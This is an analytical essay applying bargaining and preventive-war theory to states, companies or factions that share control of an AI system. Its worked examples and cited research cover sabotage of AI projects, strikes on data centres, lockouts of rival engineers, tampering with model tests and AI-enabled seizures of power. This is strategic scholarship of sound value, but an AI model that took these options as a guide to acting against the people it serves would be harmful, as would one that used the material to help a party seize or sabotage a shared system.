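Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, argued that even a large shift in power from outside the agreement need not cause a war. In most models, the two sides divide a prize and treat their future strength as given. Chadefaux lets each offer also divide the resources that decide a conflict. In his two-period model, bargaining then always stays peaceful, however large or fast the expected shift.

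In the running example of R and D, a fall of 0.2 in D's chance of winning ruled out peace. If R gave D enough chips today to limit the fall to 0.1, a peaceful division would be possible again. D would not have to trust R's promises, because if R broke them, D could use the chips to resist.

States have made bargains of this kind. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their fleets, and the United States destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. When Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, the powers restored the balance by partitioning Poland, which was not a party to the dispute. The closest precedent for a shared AI is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which put French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority. The Authority could impose fines but could not collect them by force. Chadefaux thinks its monitoring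 still mattered, because a sustained breach would have given France early warning of German intentions.

The record offers weaker evidence that such bargains prevent wars. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border; General Joffre later reversed the order, and war followed. Chadefaux replies that many successes go unseen because a state that expects its growth to alarm others may arm less. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test.

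He acknowledges several limits. Jumps and lumps in power cause trouble here too, for instance when a state acquires its first nuclear weapon. Knowledge and experience cannot be handed over, but he argues that they mostly multiply material strength, so a side with better engineers can compensate by giving up more equipment. For AI, this works while a principal needs scarce chips to use what it knows, but less well once a copied model runs on hardware that anyone can buy.

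Chadefaux shows that when the prize is also the source of power, as in Fearon's model, odds of winning that change smoothly with the division of control don't guarantee peace if the two sides value the future differently. Suppose there are two periods, each side's cost of conflict is 0.05, and D, who makes the offers, would win a conflict now with probability 0.6. R is growing so fast that a share x of control today gives D only a 2x − 1 chance of winning in the next period. If D values both periods equally, it expects 1.15 from fighting now and needs at least 0.7 of the control today to do as well in peace. An R that also values both periods equally would concede up to 0.73, since its growth will soon restore its position. An R that cares only about the present would concede at most 0.65, which is less than D needs, so the two would fight.

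Chadefaux suggests that the most dangerous pair may be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, assuming autocrats are more patient, but he admits that discount factors are hard to observe. Among AI developers, a rising company that must meet this year's payroll could be the impatient party.

Outsiders add another difficulty, because a state that gives up arms to reassure one neighbour also weakens itself against every other neighbour. Chadefaux's three-player model shows only that this problem can lead to war, since it assumes that there are no alliances and that two of the players cannot deal with each other. The problem is probably the most serious obstacle for a shared AI, because a principal that transfers chips to a partner falls behind rivals outside the project who have made no commitments to it.

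Politics at home can also block a transfer. After Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi signed a further naval agreement in London in 1930, someone tried to assassinate him. A transfer spread over several years depends on whether the next leader is willing to continue it.

### Whether advanced AI brings a jump

The danger for principals who share an AI depends heavily on whether a final step in capability would suddenly let its holder dominate everyone else. If so, the step works like the river, and making each concession smaller does not remove the danger. Some models assume such a step. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)*, for example, assumes that the first side to reach an AGI that serves it gains absolute dominance and that nobody can threaten to strike back. The model's prediction of pre-emption depends on these assumptions.

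Fearon rejected the assumption in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a comparatively tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Wealth from AI would not change that. A state with AGI could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying every enemy weapon in a first strike or by building a nearly perfect defence.

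Fearon thinks neither is likely. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same time, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. (If 1,000 independent steps each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only 37% of the time.) The defender can add decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its control systems off from outside networks. If missile defences improved, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon allows that an AI capable of controlling minds could defeat all this, but he considers such an AI fanciful. He concludes that reaching AGI first would bring no "discontinuous leap in classical military advantage".

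Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the possibility of a jump more seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", an overwhelming lead over rivals who could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", which would require a way around that retaliation. They think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might provide a strategic monopoly.

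*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how this could happen by the mid-2030s. On this account, disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't afford to keep up. If AI did most of the design and engineering, an interceptor might cost $100,000, and the leading state could afford tens of thousands of them in orbit, along with radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines. A rival without such AI would still pay the old prices for its missiles.

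Pimpale's figures do not quite support a tenfold fall in costs. Research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two launch companies the article examines, so even if AI made both free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this. A device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. The article also offers no defense against Fearon's smuggled bombs, which neither interceptors nor submarine-hunting drones would stop.

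Speed is a better objection to Fearon, because his argument relies on defenders having time to respond. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani largely agreed with him, noting that a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. But they added that a fast takeoff, in which AI improves abruptly, could change their conclusion. There is a partial precedent for submarines losing their protection, since the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet ones for periods between the 1960s and the 1980s. New submarines take years to build, but according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI (2025)*, AI agents can test a thousand new algorithms for factoring numbers, a task that matters for breaking codes, in minutes and for a few hundred dollars.

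Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, address the continuity of p(x) almost directly. They number levels of AI capability and doubt that any one level gives its holder control over a rival just one level behind. Such control might require being at level 30 while the rival is at level 15. A large lead would also be hard to keep, since the leading companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a state that expects to lose may attack or sabotage the leader's project.

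Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument makes a jump between neighbouring levels less likely, but A might pass through many levels between one round of bargaining and the next. If A could go from level 15 to level 30 between two meetings, B would face a jump even though each step was smooth. They answer that such an intelligence explosion might leave no human in control, so nobody would have the advantage. That is a good reason for A not to race, but it doesn't give B a reason to concede, because B loses whether A gains the advantage or nobody does.

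On the evidence so far, Fearon has the stronger case about states with well-protected nuclear weapons, as long as they have years to respond. His argument shows that an attacker could hardly be confident of success, but not that its rivals would feel safe. *Demonstrating Restraint (2026)* finds it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, yet expects foreign governments to worry about one as AI improves. In the same volume as Fearon's essay, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect stability whatever the technology can actually do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) treat the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as a security risk in itself. In the bargaining model, B decides whether to fight based on its own estimate of p(x), so B's mistaken belief that power will jump can start a conflict.

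Nuclear weapons may also do little to protect a principal's share of an AI. They deter attacks on interests that a state would risk its own cities to defend. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect an American arsenal to keep deterring an invasion of the United States, but doubt that Washington could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A threat of nuclear war over a few points of weight in an AI's objective would be even less credible. Even if Fearon is right and no state can conquer another, one principal could take over a shared AI in small steps.

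### Companies and factions without nuclear weapons

Many possible principals have no nuclear weapons. Fearon limits his essay's main conclusion to nuclear-armed states and accepts that AI could help an army take territory from a state without nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons existed, a state's ability to defend itself depended heavily on the size of its economy and forces, and this is still true for principals that lack nuclear weapons.

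Courts give companies in the same country some of the protection that an arsenal gives a state. If a judge would divide the chips and the model according to the contract, no matter which company held the passwords, control would add little power. With a slope of 0.1, the division would settle at 0.56, close to where it began. But if the company in control can train two new generations of the model before the court rules, the other may win its case and recover only a share in an obsolete system.

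A lead in the market can also help a company extend that lead. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models how an early lead in AGI could become permanent when better technology brings more sales and the profits pay for still better technology. A small gain in control now would then bring a large gain in power later, but without any sudden jump, so the weaker company would be more likely to lose its share gradually than to fight.

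Factions within a government have less protection, because the courts and the army may be what they are fighting over. Anyone who seizes a state today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* quotes a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that a single person could have millions of superintelligent AI systems helping to seize power. Such a person would not need those soldiers and officials. The odds of a successful seizure would then jump when AI replaced the last group whose cooperation mattered, and a rival faction would have good reason to resist any concession that brought that point closer. Fearon's argument about submarines and smuggled bombs does not apply here, since a faction can hardly deter its rivals by threatening to destroy the capital they share.

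## Uncertainty about whom the shared AI will empower

In most of the examples so far, R and D both knew that R would gain. Principals who sign an agreement about an AI that nobody has built yet may not know who will gain. The system might favour the one with more factories, the one with better data, or the one whose engineers first learn to use it well. This uncertainty can make a deal easier to sign, but the deal then has to hold after the principals learn who gained.

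### Insurance before anyone knows

Suppose A and B expect that, without a deal, one of them will end up with 0.9 of what AI produces and the other with 0.1, at even odds. Both are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a sure share to a gamble with the same average. If a share x is worth √x to each, the gamble is worth (√0.9 + √0.1)/2 ≈ 0.632, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.4. A guaranteed division insures each against ending up weak, so both prefer any that gives each between 0.4 and 0.6 to taking their chances, even if going separate ways would waste nothing.

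Brennan and Buchanan (2000), in *The Reason of Rules*, first published in 1985, called this kind of ignorance a veil of uncertainty. They worked in constitutional economics, the study of how people choose the rules they will later live under. The better-known veil of ignorance comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. According to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), Rawls assumes this knowledge away, while Buchanan relies on what people really do not know about their future. Buchanan's standard example, according to an essay from Econlib, is accident law. Even people who know a great deal about themselves rarely know whether they will one day cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly everyone can agree on fair liability rules.

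The ignorance has to be real, so a principal with an obvious head start will not accept equal terms. If A has an 80% chance of being the strong one, A values the gamble as much as a sure share of 0.68, and B values it as much as 0.20. Both still gain from a fixed division, but only if it gives A between 0.68 and 0.80. Long-lived, general rules leave more room for agreement. A government may know who will need the most computing time next year but not who will want to amend the AI's objective in 20 years. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, an essay on Brennan and Buchanan's book, accepts that uncertainty makes agreement on rules much easier, but leaves open whether it can produce the unanimity that their theory requires.

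The argument also holds only if the principals are risk-averse. A principal that values every unit of output equally gains nothing from insurance, and one that cares only about coming first would prefer the gamble.

### After the result

Suppose A turns out to be the strong one. A agreed to an equal split but could leave with 0.9, so it will keep its word only if the penalty for leaving is at least 0.4. If the penalty is 0.1, A will insist on 0.8. Both could have foreseen this at signing, when the only believable promise was that the winner would take 0.8 and the loser would get 0.2. Each would have valued that promise as much as a guaranteed share of 0.45, compared with 0.4 for no deal and 0.5 for an equal split. Half the benefit of insurance is lost because the winner cannot commit to an equal split.

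The promise is much stronger if power keeps changing hands. Suppose a coin flip decides the winner each year, and whoever breaks the agreement can never share again. With a discount factor of 0.9, this year's winner can take a 0.9 share now and face the gamble alone in later years, which is worth 0.95 + 9 × 0.632 = 6.64. Keeping to the equal split is worth 10 × √0.5 = 7.07, so the winner stays, as it would at any discount factor above about 0.76. But if the first year's result is permanent, the winner can expect 9.49 from leaving, and the equal split fails. Mutual insurance therefore suits principals who expect to overtake each other repeatedly, but works poorly for those who expect one AI system to settle the order for good.

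News of a future shift in power can give one side a reason to attack before the shift happens. In the earlier model of conflict, where payoffs are simple averages, suppose A and B would each win a conflict this year with probability 0.5, and next year one of them will win with probability 0.9. While nobody knows which, each side expects its chance of winning to stay the same on average, so neither has a reason to strike. Then a test shows that A will be the stronger side, and B now expects its chance of winning to fall by 0.4. With the same discount factor and costs as before, any fall above 0.16 rules out peace, so B has a reason to attack even though the test hasn't changed what either side can do today.

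### When forecasts differ

The principals may also disagree about who will gain. Suppose each is confident that its own chance of winning a conflict will rise from 0.5 to 0.7 next year. Neither expects to decline, so neither has a reason for preventive action. But each expects that from next year it could secure 0.65 of the output by fighting, so it will accept no smaller permanent share. Together they demand 1.3 times the output, so they are likely to stay at peace for now but refuse to share an AI.

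Two pessimists, by contrast, could easily agree on a division but have nobody to enforce it. If each expects its chance to fall to 0.3, each would accept a permanent share of 0.25, so any division that gave both at least that much would suit them. Without enforcement, each expects a fall of 0.2, which is more than 0.16, and may therefore want to strike while the odds are still even. Each also worries that the other is thinking the same. A principal could easily become pessimistic, since it sees its own delays and failed training runs every day but hears mostly about its rival's successes.

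The optimists can still reach a deal, because people who disagree about the future can bet on it. They could agree that whichever of them turns out stronger will get the larger share. Each expects to win, so each prefers the bet to an equal split. Critch developed this idea into a theorem about what a shared AI should do.

### An AI that settles its principals' bets

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two principals who build one machine and hold different beliefs about the world. They want a policy, a complete plan for what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other. Each principal judges the policies by the beliefs it holds when they sign the agreement.

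If the principals share the same beliefs, the economist John Harsanyi had already given the answer: the machine should maximise a weighted sum of their payoffs, with weights that never change. Critch proved that with different beliefs the weights must move. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are starting weights w_A and w_B such that, at every step, the machine picks the action that maximises

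w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B.

Here P_A is the probability that A's original beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. E_A is the payoff A would now expect from the action, by A's own beliefs. P_B and E_B are the same for B. A principal whose beliefs predicted the observations well has a high P, so the machine gives that principal's aims more weight from then on.

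In the proof, the machine may choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected payoffs it can reach form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal pair therefore maximises some fixed weighted sum of the two payoffs. The machine would maximise the same sum in an imaginary world where a single hidden coin toss had decided both whose beliefs are true and whose payoff counts, with the weights as the odds. A rational machine in that world would use Bayes' rule to update those odds as it made observations, and the updated odds are the shifting weights.

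Critch gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a payoff of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show it as red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will show green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No machine with fixed weights can give them both an expected payoff of 27.

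A longer example shows how the weights change. Suppose A and B will divide the output of a shared AI after two years, and they disagree about whether bigger training runs will keep bringing large gains. A puts the probability of a large gain from each year's run at 0.8, and B puts it at 0.4. They start with equal weights. Let each principal's payoff be the logarithm of its share, which makes both risk-averse and means that the best division gives each a share equal to its weight.

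| What the AI observes | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Large gain in year 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Small gain in year 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Large gains in both years | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One large gain and one small | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Small gains in both years | 0.10 | 0.90 |

For instance, A assigned a record of two small gains a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and B assigned it 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, a ratio of one to nine. The last three rows show what the principals would receive. At signing, A values this arrangement as much as a guaranteed share of 0.59, and B as much as 0.58. These shares add up to 1.17 of a stake worth 1, which is why the bet attracts both of them.

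### How the bet strains the deal

If the first year brings only a small gain, A can now get at most 0.4. It still thinks a large gain next year is likely, but it values the rest of the deal at only 0.30. If A could leave with 0.4, it would want to break the deal after a single observation, even though the deal was efficient when both signed it.

A's smaller weight does not by itself make A a declining party, because A may still have the same chips, staff and legal rights. Its disagreement point worsens when the AI starts working mainly for B and that work adds to B's strength. A can see this coming after the first year, so it has a reason to act before the second. The theorem does not cover this. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest that making the implicit bets explicit could help negotiators, provided they "remained willing to uphold the contract" after the bets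 were settled. They leave principals who keep some active control over the system to future work, although almost every principal of a real shared AI would keep some. Such a principal might also interfere with the evidence. If A's weight depends on a test of this year's model, A has a motive to influence how the engineers run it.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small version to see how the losing principal would fare. Their software agent moved across a grid with two goals. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work as intended. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that a fifth of the moves would go wrong. In a world where every move worked, the agent first headed for goal 2. It turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row, which had only a 17%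 chance under the second principal's beliefs. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so the weight on that principal's goal fell to zero at once.

At each point along the way, Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations to estimate what the losing principal, given its own beliefs, would expect from then on. The second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply, while the first principal's collapsed after one move. Desai and colleagues warn that principals in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Neither principal in the experiment could do so, so the result shows how suddenly a motive to defect can appear but doesn't measure how often anyone would act on it.

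Limiting the bet would help keep both parties in the deal. In the two-year example, suppose the deal never lets either share fall below 0.4, which is what each party could get by leaving, so neither ever gains by leaving. At signing, A then values the deal as much as a guaranteed share of 0.52, and B values it as much as a guaranteed share of 0.56. Both values are lower than under the full bet but higher than under an equal split.

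When two optimists bet on which of them will become stronger, the winner also has the better disagreement point, so the terms move in the same direction as power. Two pessimists each predict their own decline. The efficient bet therefore gives more weight to the one that does decline, because its prediction was more accurate. As in the insurance problem, but with larger stakes, the principal that becomes stronger must then accept less weight in the AI's objectives just when it could most easily refuse.

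Critch lists several further gaps. The theorem allows a policy that serves one principal and ignores the other, so it does not ensure that each does better than its disagreement point. It also assumes each principal knows what the other believes and has already learned what it can from the disagreement. If B knows something A does not, A should revise its beliefs before it bets, or offer B some weight in return for the information. A principal may also lie about its beliefs or exaggerate how well it could do alone. This last problem looks the hardest for governments and companies, which guard the information the machine would need.

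### Preparations that nobody can see

Uncertainty about what a rival is doing now is more dangerous than uncertainty about who will eventually gain. Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts come from deliberate military investment, which a state can choose not to make. If everyone could see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack would deter it, and there would be peace. A state that can invest in secret may hope to finish before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without proof that the state is investing.

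A simplified version shows why some of these attacks hit a side that has kept its promise. Suppose R can secretly train its own model, which lowers its payoff by 0.1. If it succeeds, it gains 2 and D loses 2. A strike by D would stop any secret training but lower D's payoff by 0.5 and R's by 1. D's monitoring catches half of all secret runs, and D strikes whenever it catches one. R would gain from cheating if D never struck on suspicion alone, and D would always strike if R always cheated. In equilibrium, therefore, both randomize. R cheats 40% of the time, and D strikes 80% of the time when it sees no cheating. In three-quarters of the strikes made without evidence, R was keeping its promise.

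Mistaken strikes are more common when striking does less harm to D. If a strike lowered D's payoff by only 0.2, D would be willing to attack on a weaker suspicion, and nine in ten strikes without evidence would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in their fuller model, where a more effective preventive war is more likely to target states that are not arming. Better monitoring can remove the problem. If D caught two-thirds of secret runs, R would lose by cheating and D would have no reason to strike on suspicion.

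Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and investigators after the war found none. Debs and Monteiro argue that an inspection that found nothing could not reassure Washington, because a well-hidden programme would have produced the same result, and that American leaders were less willing to tolerate the doubt after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The expectation of a quick and easy war also fits their theory. But American intelligence agencies overstated what they knew, and officials overstated it further in public, so the war was partly the result of poor judgement, which a model of rational suspicion cannot explain.

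Principals who share an AI could easily end up in a similar position. A data centre is hard to hide, but an outsider may not be able to tell whether it is serving customers or training a rival model. An attacker might also expect to lose little by launching a cyberattack on it, and in this model that makes mistaken attacks more likely.

### Learning that makes conflict worse

When private information is the only obstacle to a deal, fighting tends to lead to a settlement because it reveals more about the two sides' strength. Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011), in *Information, Commitment, and War*, combined private information with shifting power and found that what a side learns by fighting can instead persuade it to keep fighting. A war can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer it lasts, and a side's aims can grow as it becomes surer that its opponent will be unacceptably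 strong later.

Suppose D would fight over any expected fall in its chances above 0.15, as in the first numerical example. It thinks R's growth will lower its chances by either 0.05 or 0.25, with a one-in-three chance of the larger fall. The expected fall is about 0.12, so a deal is possible. During a dispute, D withholds its chips for three months, and R copes better than D expected. D now puts the chance of the larger fall at two in three, which raises the expected fall to about 0.18. Because this is above 0.15, D breaks up the project while it still can. If power were not shifting, learning that R was tougher than it looked would have led D to ask for less instead.

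Learning seems to do this kind of damage only when power also shifts. In *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) examine the fear, which they trace to Pericles, that a side that gives way will immediately face a greater demand. In their model, after D accepts R's offer, R may withdraw it and ask for more. In the earlier case, D will settle for 0.3 only if conflict would cost it a lot. If D accepts 0.3, R learns that D has high costs, but R has no reason to reopen the deal because 0.3 is already the least that such a D would take. A principal that accepts a modest weight therefore need not expect new demands merely because it accepted, but it should expect them if R will soon be stronger.

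### Disclosure in technology races

Models of technology races give only qualified support to the idea that principals should publish everything they know about each other's capabilities, at least for the situation the principals would face if their deal failed and each built its own AI.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states that each divide their effort between speed and safety. A state's performance is its research capability minus the effort it puts into safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning the race, and the winner's safety effort determines the chance that its technology works rather than causing a disaster that harms both states. The model's "decisiveness" determines how much a small lead matters. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1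 and 73% when it is 10.

They compared races in which neither state knows even its own capability, in which each knows only its own, and in which both know everything. The race was always at least as safe when neither state knew its own capability as when each knew only its own. This is because learning that it is weak gives a state a reason to cut corners, which it can't tell would be worthwhile without that information.

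When both capabilities are published, states that find they are far apart compete less, but states that find they are close cut safety drastically to edge ahead. The first effect is larger when decisiveness is low, so public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge, but it can be more dangerous when decisiveness is high. In the simulation for bitter rivals, this change happens at a decisiveness of about 6. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, and losing to the rival is nine-tenths as bad as a disaster, a leader who is ahead by 0.09 runs a 90% risk of disaster, while one ahead by 0.9 or more runs none. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed throughout that the better performer always wins, which explains why it found openness between bitter rivals dangerous.

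Emery-Xu and colleagues match their results to historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed him. The United States built missiles quickly to catch up with a Soviet lead that did not exist. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Honest disclosure might have prevented that race. Sputnik, by contrast, spurred a race by showing Washington in October 1957 that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a regional race. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because the researchers chose them after the fact and nobody can measure how decisive each race was.

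The size of the gap also matters in related models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. *The IAEA Solution* studies a bargain in which the laggard gives up one line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A state would need to know the size of the gap to judge whether such an offer was worth making.

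None of these race models lets a declining party attack, and none includes a jointly owned AI. Applied to a jointly owned AI, they suggest that principals should treat two kinds of information differently. Evidence of what each principal is doing now, such as who is training which model, makes mistaken strikes less likely and is worth sharing both before and after a deal. Forecasts of who will gain most from the system do more harm if they arrive before the terms are fixed, because they remove the uncertainty that made insurance attractive. They are also dangerous afterwards if the deal doesn't protect the likely loser. The principals therefore have good reason to agree on their shares, and a guaranteed minimum for each, before they commission tests that could show who will gain most.

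## What a principal who expects to lose ground can do

A principal without a guaranteed minimum may discover that it is losing ground while it still has votes, engineers and chips in the project. Suppose D now receives 0.6 of the AI's yearly output of 1, and R will cut this share to 0.45 from next year on. As in the running example, D would win a conflict with probability 0.6 this year and 0.4 next year, each side would lose 0.5 in a conflict, and δ is 0.9. If D stays in and does nothing, it can expect 0.6 + 9 × 0.45 = 4.65. The table lists D's other options, roughly in order of how much D gives up by using them. Their results are assumed for illustration.

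| D's choice | Assumed result | Worth to D today | When R would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand new terms | R hands over all of this year's output | 5.05 | At once |
| Block updates | R stops gaining and D keeps 0.6 | 6.00 | At once, though not the motive |
| Withdraw money or compute | D earns 0.5 a year with its own chips | 5.00 | At once |
| Build a rival AI | D spends 0.4 now, and R must later leave it 0.55 | 5.15 | Probably during construction |
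| Sabotage the project | D spends 0.1 and delays its decline by a year | 4.69 | Perhaps never |
| Use force | D has a 0.6 chance of winning everything, at a cost of 0.5 | 5.50 | At once |

Demanding new terms has little downside for D, except that it shows R how worried D is. D should ask for things it can keep, such as cash, chips or a working copy of the model, because it can't rely much on R's promises about next year. These concessions are enough when the expected decline is mild. For example, if R would push D's share down only to 0.5, getting all of this year's output would bring D's total to 5.5, the same as D would get by using force.

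D can block updates only if it has a veto, and it loses its share of every improvement it blocks. As in Powell's investment model, D may refuse an upgrade that would raise total output. D would accept an upgrade that cut its share from 0.6 to 0.45 only if output rose by more than a third. R may not be able to tell whether D is protecting its share or is really worried about safety. The veto is useless if R can copy the model and upgrade the copy alone.

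Withdrawing money or compute hurts R most while R has no other supplier, so D has a reason to do it early. But D also loses its own share of what the project would have produced. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) finds that a declining power is more likely to start a preventive trade war when the power shift is larger or its own costs are lower, and that if those costs are low enough, no concession can prevent the war. By the same logic, D is more likely to withdraw its compute if it has another good use for it.

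A rival AI raises what D could get on its own, and so raises what R must offer to keep D in the project. D's engineers already know the design, which saves time, but D still pays for much of the work twice. Building a rival suits a D that expects to decline slowly, since a rival that is ready in three years doesn't help against a loss that comes next year.

Sabotage usually only delays the shift in power. A year's delay is worth 0.135 to D, or 0.035 after subtracting the 0.1 that D loses by carrying out the sabotage. If discovery would start a conflict in which D lost another 0.5, sabotage would be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery were below 7%. Sabotage makes more sense when D can use the extra time, for instance to finish its rival AI.

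In the table, force is worth more to D than anything except a working veto. D therefore has little reason to attack while its veto holds, but a strong reason to attack once it expects R to bypass the veto.

### How prevention turns into preemption

R can work out D's options too. Suppose R does not know how much a conflict would harm D, and suspects that D will attack before its position worsens. R could strike first by locking out D's engineers and taking over the data centres, which would raise R's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.5. R's expected payoff is 5.35 if D accepts its decline, 4.5 if R strikes first and 3.5 if D strikes first. R therefore does better to strike if it thinks D is more than about 46% likely to attack.

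Now suppose that a conflict would really cost D 1.5. D can expect 4.5 from attacking and 4.65 from accepting its decline, so it has no reason to attack preventively. But it would get only 3.5 if R struck first, so it does better to attack if it thinks R is more than 13% likely to strike. R fears a preventive attack that D does not want to make, and D fears that R will strike first to avoid one. Either may therefore start a conflict that both would have preferred to avoid.

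D's easier options can raise the same fears in R. If D copies the model onto its own machines, R can't tell from the copying alone whether D is preparing to leave, seeking a stronger position in the next round of talks, or protecting itself against a lockout.

### When a state might attack over AI

The research on preventive attacks over AI is about states with separate projects. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether AGI could tempt states to go to war. Clark (2025) quotes the four variables of the paper's framework in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research.

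The risk of an attack depends partly on the expected shift in the balance of power. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that falls behind has time to catch up, so it has less reason to fight.

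Another factor is how well preventive action would work. If a rival's project depends on a few data centres, an attack might stop it. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no small group of them is worth attacking.

Leaders also consider the consequences of an attack, above all the danger of a general war. They might risk one if they thought that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and that they could use force without starting a war that would destroy them anyway.

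The remaining variable is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. This includes the fear that the rival will demand too much once it is stronger, as D fears R will. A state that expects its rival to stay moderate loses less by falling behind.

Burdette and Demelash applied the framework to three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. The abstract of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this judgement. Both versions also find that a preventive attack is more likely to be made to protect a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. For a shared AI, this suggests that if R came to control the system, it might attack the rival AI that D was building as insurance.

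Leaders' beliefs matter for most of these variables. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes policy exercises in which participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. The exercises show how people reason about AGI, but not how often governments would act this way. Clark sees a dilemma here, because teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely.

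The option of military strikes has entered public debate. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report in which Jacob Stokes, a former national security adviser, calls on the United States to start preparing for China's AI development with drills. Stokes has in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough, which would make the United States the declining party. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes his warning that strikes on data centres would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

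### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, they expect its rivals to disable the project, by cyberattack if possible and by striking data centres if necessary. Since every state can expect this, none should try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that Washington might threaten China's data centres if China came close to superintelligence, and that Russia, which has little chance of building it first, might do the same to the United States.

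In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney splits the argument into three claims about an American lead. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70% likely, in Delaney's estimate). If so, China would carry out sabotage that delayed American development by at least six months (60%). The United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. The figure is rough because China's willingness to attack depends partly on whether it expects the United States to back down.

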